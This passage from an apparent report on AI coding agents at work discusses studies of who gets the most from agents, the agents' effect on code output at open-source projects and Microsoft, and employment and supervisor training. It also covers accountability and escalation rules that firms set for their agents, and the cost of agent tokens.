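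Knowing the subject mattered more than being a programmer when directing an agent. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations had a verified success rate of 34%, compared with 29% for everyone else. Managers did slightly better than the software professionals, though Anthropic suggests this may be because managers are more likely to tell the agent when they're satisfied. A dispatcher who knows which shops refuse afternoon deliveries may therefore direct an agent better than a programmer who doesn't.

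Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. So a session that went badly for other reasons could make a capable user look like a novice. The study excludes agents that run without a person in the conversation, which have the most room for initiative.

### What agents add to output

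*Agentic Much?* (2026) estimated that 22% to 29% of 128,018 projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, had adopted coding agents within months of their arrival.

The effect of these agents is hard to separate from that of earlier generative AI, because many developers already had assistants that suggested code as they typed. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon University, comes closest to separating the two. It compares open-source projects that adopted agents with similar projects that hadn't yet done so or never did, and analyses projects with no trace of earlier AI tools separately from those that had used AI-assisted editors first.

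| Change after adopting agents | Agents were the first AI tool | AI-assisted editor came first |
|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +3% |
| Lines of code added | +77% | −6% |
| Code complexity | +35% | +43% |

Neither the 3% rise nor the 6% fall was statistically significant, and the 3% estimate is compatible with anything from a 14% fall to a 23% rise. The earlier tools may already have produced most of the gain, in which case crediting agents with the whole 36% would also credit them with generative AI's contribution. But the second group had only 117 projects, and they were larger and more popular, so their maintainers may have been slower to accept an agent's changes. Complexity in those projects was already higher than expected two months before they adopted agents, so agents may not explain all of that increase.

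Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, report a larger gain among tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft. Those who adopted Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in early 2026 merged about 24% more pull requests (completed packages of code changes) than they would have otherwise. Microsoft's engineers had used other versions of Copilot for years, so this gain is in addition to what those tools had already contributed. But one of those versions had an agent mode, so this isn't a clean comparison between agents and generative AI either.

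The two results may differ because Microsoft's engineers had newer agents, or because paid engineers have colleagues whose job includes reviewing their code. Microsoft also owns GitHub, which sells Copilot, so its researchers have an interest in the outcome. They caution that the number of merged pull requests is not a measure of the value delivered. If agents lead people to split their work into smaller pull requests, the number can rise without more work being done.

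### Hiring and layoffs

Neither study tracked employment, which could rise or fall when each worker produces more. If 100 engineers each produce 24% more, the company could do the same work with 81 people. But if cheaper software leads customers to want 40% more of it, the company would need 113. In the model of legal work, cheaper tasks need not change employment straight away if the existing lawyers take on more.

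Surveys have found little change so far. Most firms in *Firm Data on AI* reported no effect on employment over three years, but the survey covers every kind of AI, and much of the period came before agents were common. Total employment can also stay steady while the mix of people hired changes. A firm that replaces ten departing juniors with ten experienced people reports no effect, despite cutting ten entry-level jobs. Layoff announcements are also hard to interpret, since a company with falling sales may prefer to blame AI.

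Klein and Wieczorek expect agents to produce very small firms with very high revenue. They cite WhatsApp, which had about 55 employees and 450 million users when Facebook bought it in 2014, and Midjourney, which has an estimated $200 million in revenue and fewer than 40 employees. Neither example is evidence about agents, because WhatsApp reached that scale long before agents existed and Midjourney sells generated images. For years, software has allowed a few tiny companies to serve huge markets, while most firms have stayed much larger.

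To isolate the effect of agents on jobs, researchers could repeat the Carnegie Mellon comparison with payroll records. They would follow firms that already used generative AI and compare hiring at those that added agents with hiring at those that didn't.

### Where future supervisors come from

The Claude Code study gives some support to Catalini and colleagues' concern about losing the junior work that trains people, since novices got much less from the agent and gave up more often. If a firm stops hiring beginners, it may eventually run short of people who can direct its agents or spot their mistakes.

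The study also gives a reason to worry less, because most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, and experts did only modestly better than intermediates. A firm may therefore only need to give its future supervisors a working knowledge of the job, rather than twenty years of experience. That might be enough for coding, where tests catch many errors, but not for judging which customers are about to leave.

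AI can also help beginners directly. Klein and Wieczorek cite *Generative AI at Work*, a 2023 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which generative AI tools raised workers' productivity by 14% on average and by 34% for novices. They attribute the gain to the tools spreading the best workers' methods. The contrast with Claude Code may arise because a tool that suggests what to do next gives novices knowledge they lack, whereas an agent needs the user to define the job and judge the result. But the two studies measured different things, and neither shows that novices still perform better without the tool, which is what training should achieve.

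Training also depends on which cases the agent takes. Suppose four junior clerks at the wholesaler share 1,000 late orders a year, of which 50 are awkward, so each clerk sees about 12 awkward cases. If the agent takes the 950 routine orders and one clerk handles the rest, that clerk sees as many awkward cases in a year as each clerk used to see in four. But the firm now trains one person instead of four, and that clerk may struggle with awkward cases without having handled many routine ones first. If the agent takes the awkward cases too, nobody learns from them.

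Approving the agent's work is a poor substitute for doing it if the clerk approves without checking. The wholesaler could have a trainee decide what to do about an order before seeing the agent's proposal, then compare the two. This takes longer than letting the agent do everything, but it also provides an independent check on the agent.

The cost of training may still discourage firms. Suppose it costs £15,000 more to train a clerk than to have an agent do the clerk's work, and half of the trainees leave. Each supervisor the firm keeps has then cost £30,000. If the firm can recruit one from a competitor for £20,000, it will stop training, and so will its competitors. The cost of recruiting supervisors should then rise until training is the cheaper option again, but training a supervisor takes years, so firms could be short of them for a long time.

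None of this proves that the shortage will happen. The Microsoft study lasted about four months and Anthropic's data cover seven, both far too short to show whether today's juniors become good supervisors.

### What firms are changing

Some changes in people's roles are already visible. Microsoft surveyed people who had attended an internal event about agents and received 609 responses. Some respondents described doing more for their teams, such as updating documentation, trying out ideas for apps and building tools for colleagues, though people who attend such an event are probably keener on agents than most. Anthropic found a similar broadening in the use of Claude Code, where writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20% of sessions in seven months. Outside software, use grew fastest among people in management, sales and law.

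Colleagues strongly influenced who started using an agent. At Microsoft, an engineer's odds of trying Copilot CLI in a given week were 82% higher if their manager had recently used it, and about three times as high if more than a quarter of the engineers under their manager's manager had. Engineers who had used Copilot in their code editor were more likely to try the new tool but less likely to keep using it, perhaps because it added less to what they already had. A company that counts the employees who have tried an agent will therefore overestimate how many have changed the way they work.

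Firms also need to decide who answers for each agent. Hadfield and Koh discuss a rule requiring every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a legally accountable person or company. They point out that the law rarely holds people responsible for what they couldn't foresee or control, and instructions to agents are becoming more general. A firm can assign responsibility without such a law. If the wholesaler names one dispatcher as the owner of its delivery agent, that person can review its permissions and has a reason to notice when it books too many trucks. The dispatcher also needs the power to stop the agent, because otherwise they would be blamed for actions they couldn't prevent.

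Some products, including Skyfall AI's, already have escalation rules, which determine when an agent must involve a person. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* suggests delegating routine, reversible actions broadly and requiring stronger authorisation for costly or irreversible ones. The wholesaler could let the agent change delivery dates by itself but have it send any credit above £50 to the dispatcher. The firm has to consider the length of the dispatcher's queue when it sets that limit, because the rule fails if it sends the dispatcher more cases than anyone can read.

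Firms have also withdrawn agents that people were using. Shortly after the Microsoft study ended in April 2026, Microsoft announced internally that it would discontinue Claude Code licences for most of its engineers and move them to Copilot CLI. Engineers who adopted either tool were merging more code, so the decision doesn't show that Claude Code had failed. Microsoft had an obvious interest in using its own product, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues note that a large organisation can spend millions of dollars a year on the tokens such agents use. They cite a Fortune report that one Meta employee averaged 281 billion tokens in 30 days, which would cost more than $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens. At that level of spending, a finance department may cancel an agent that its users want to keep.
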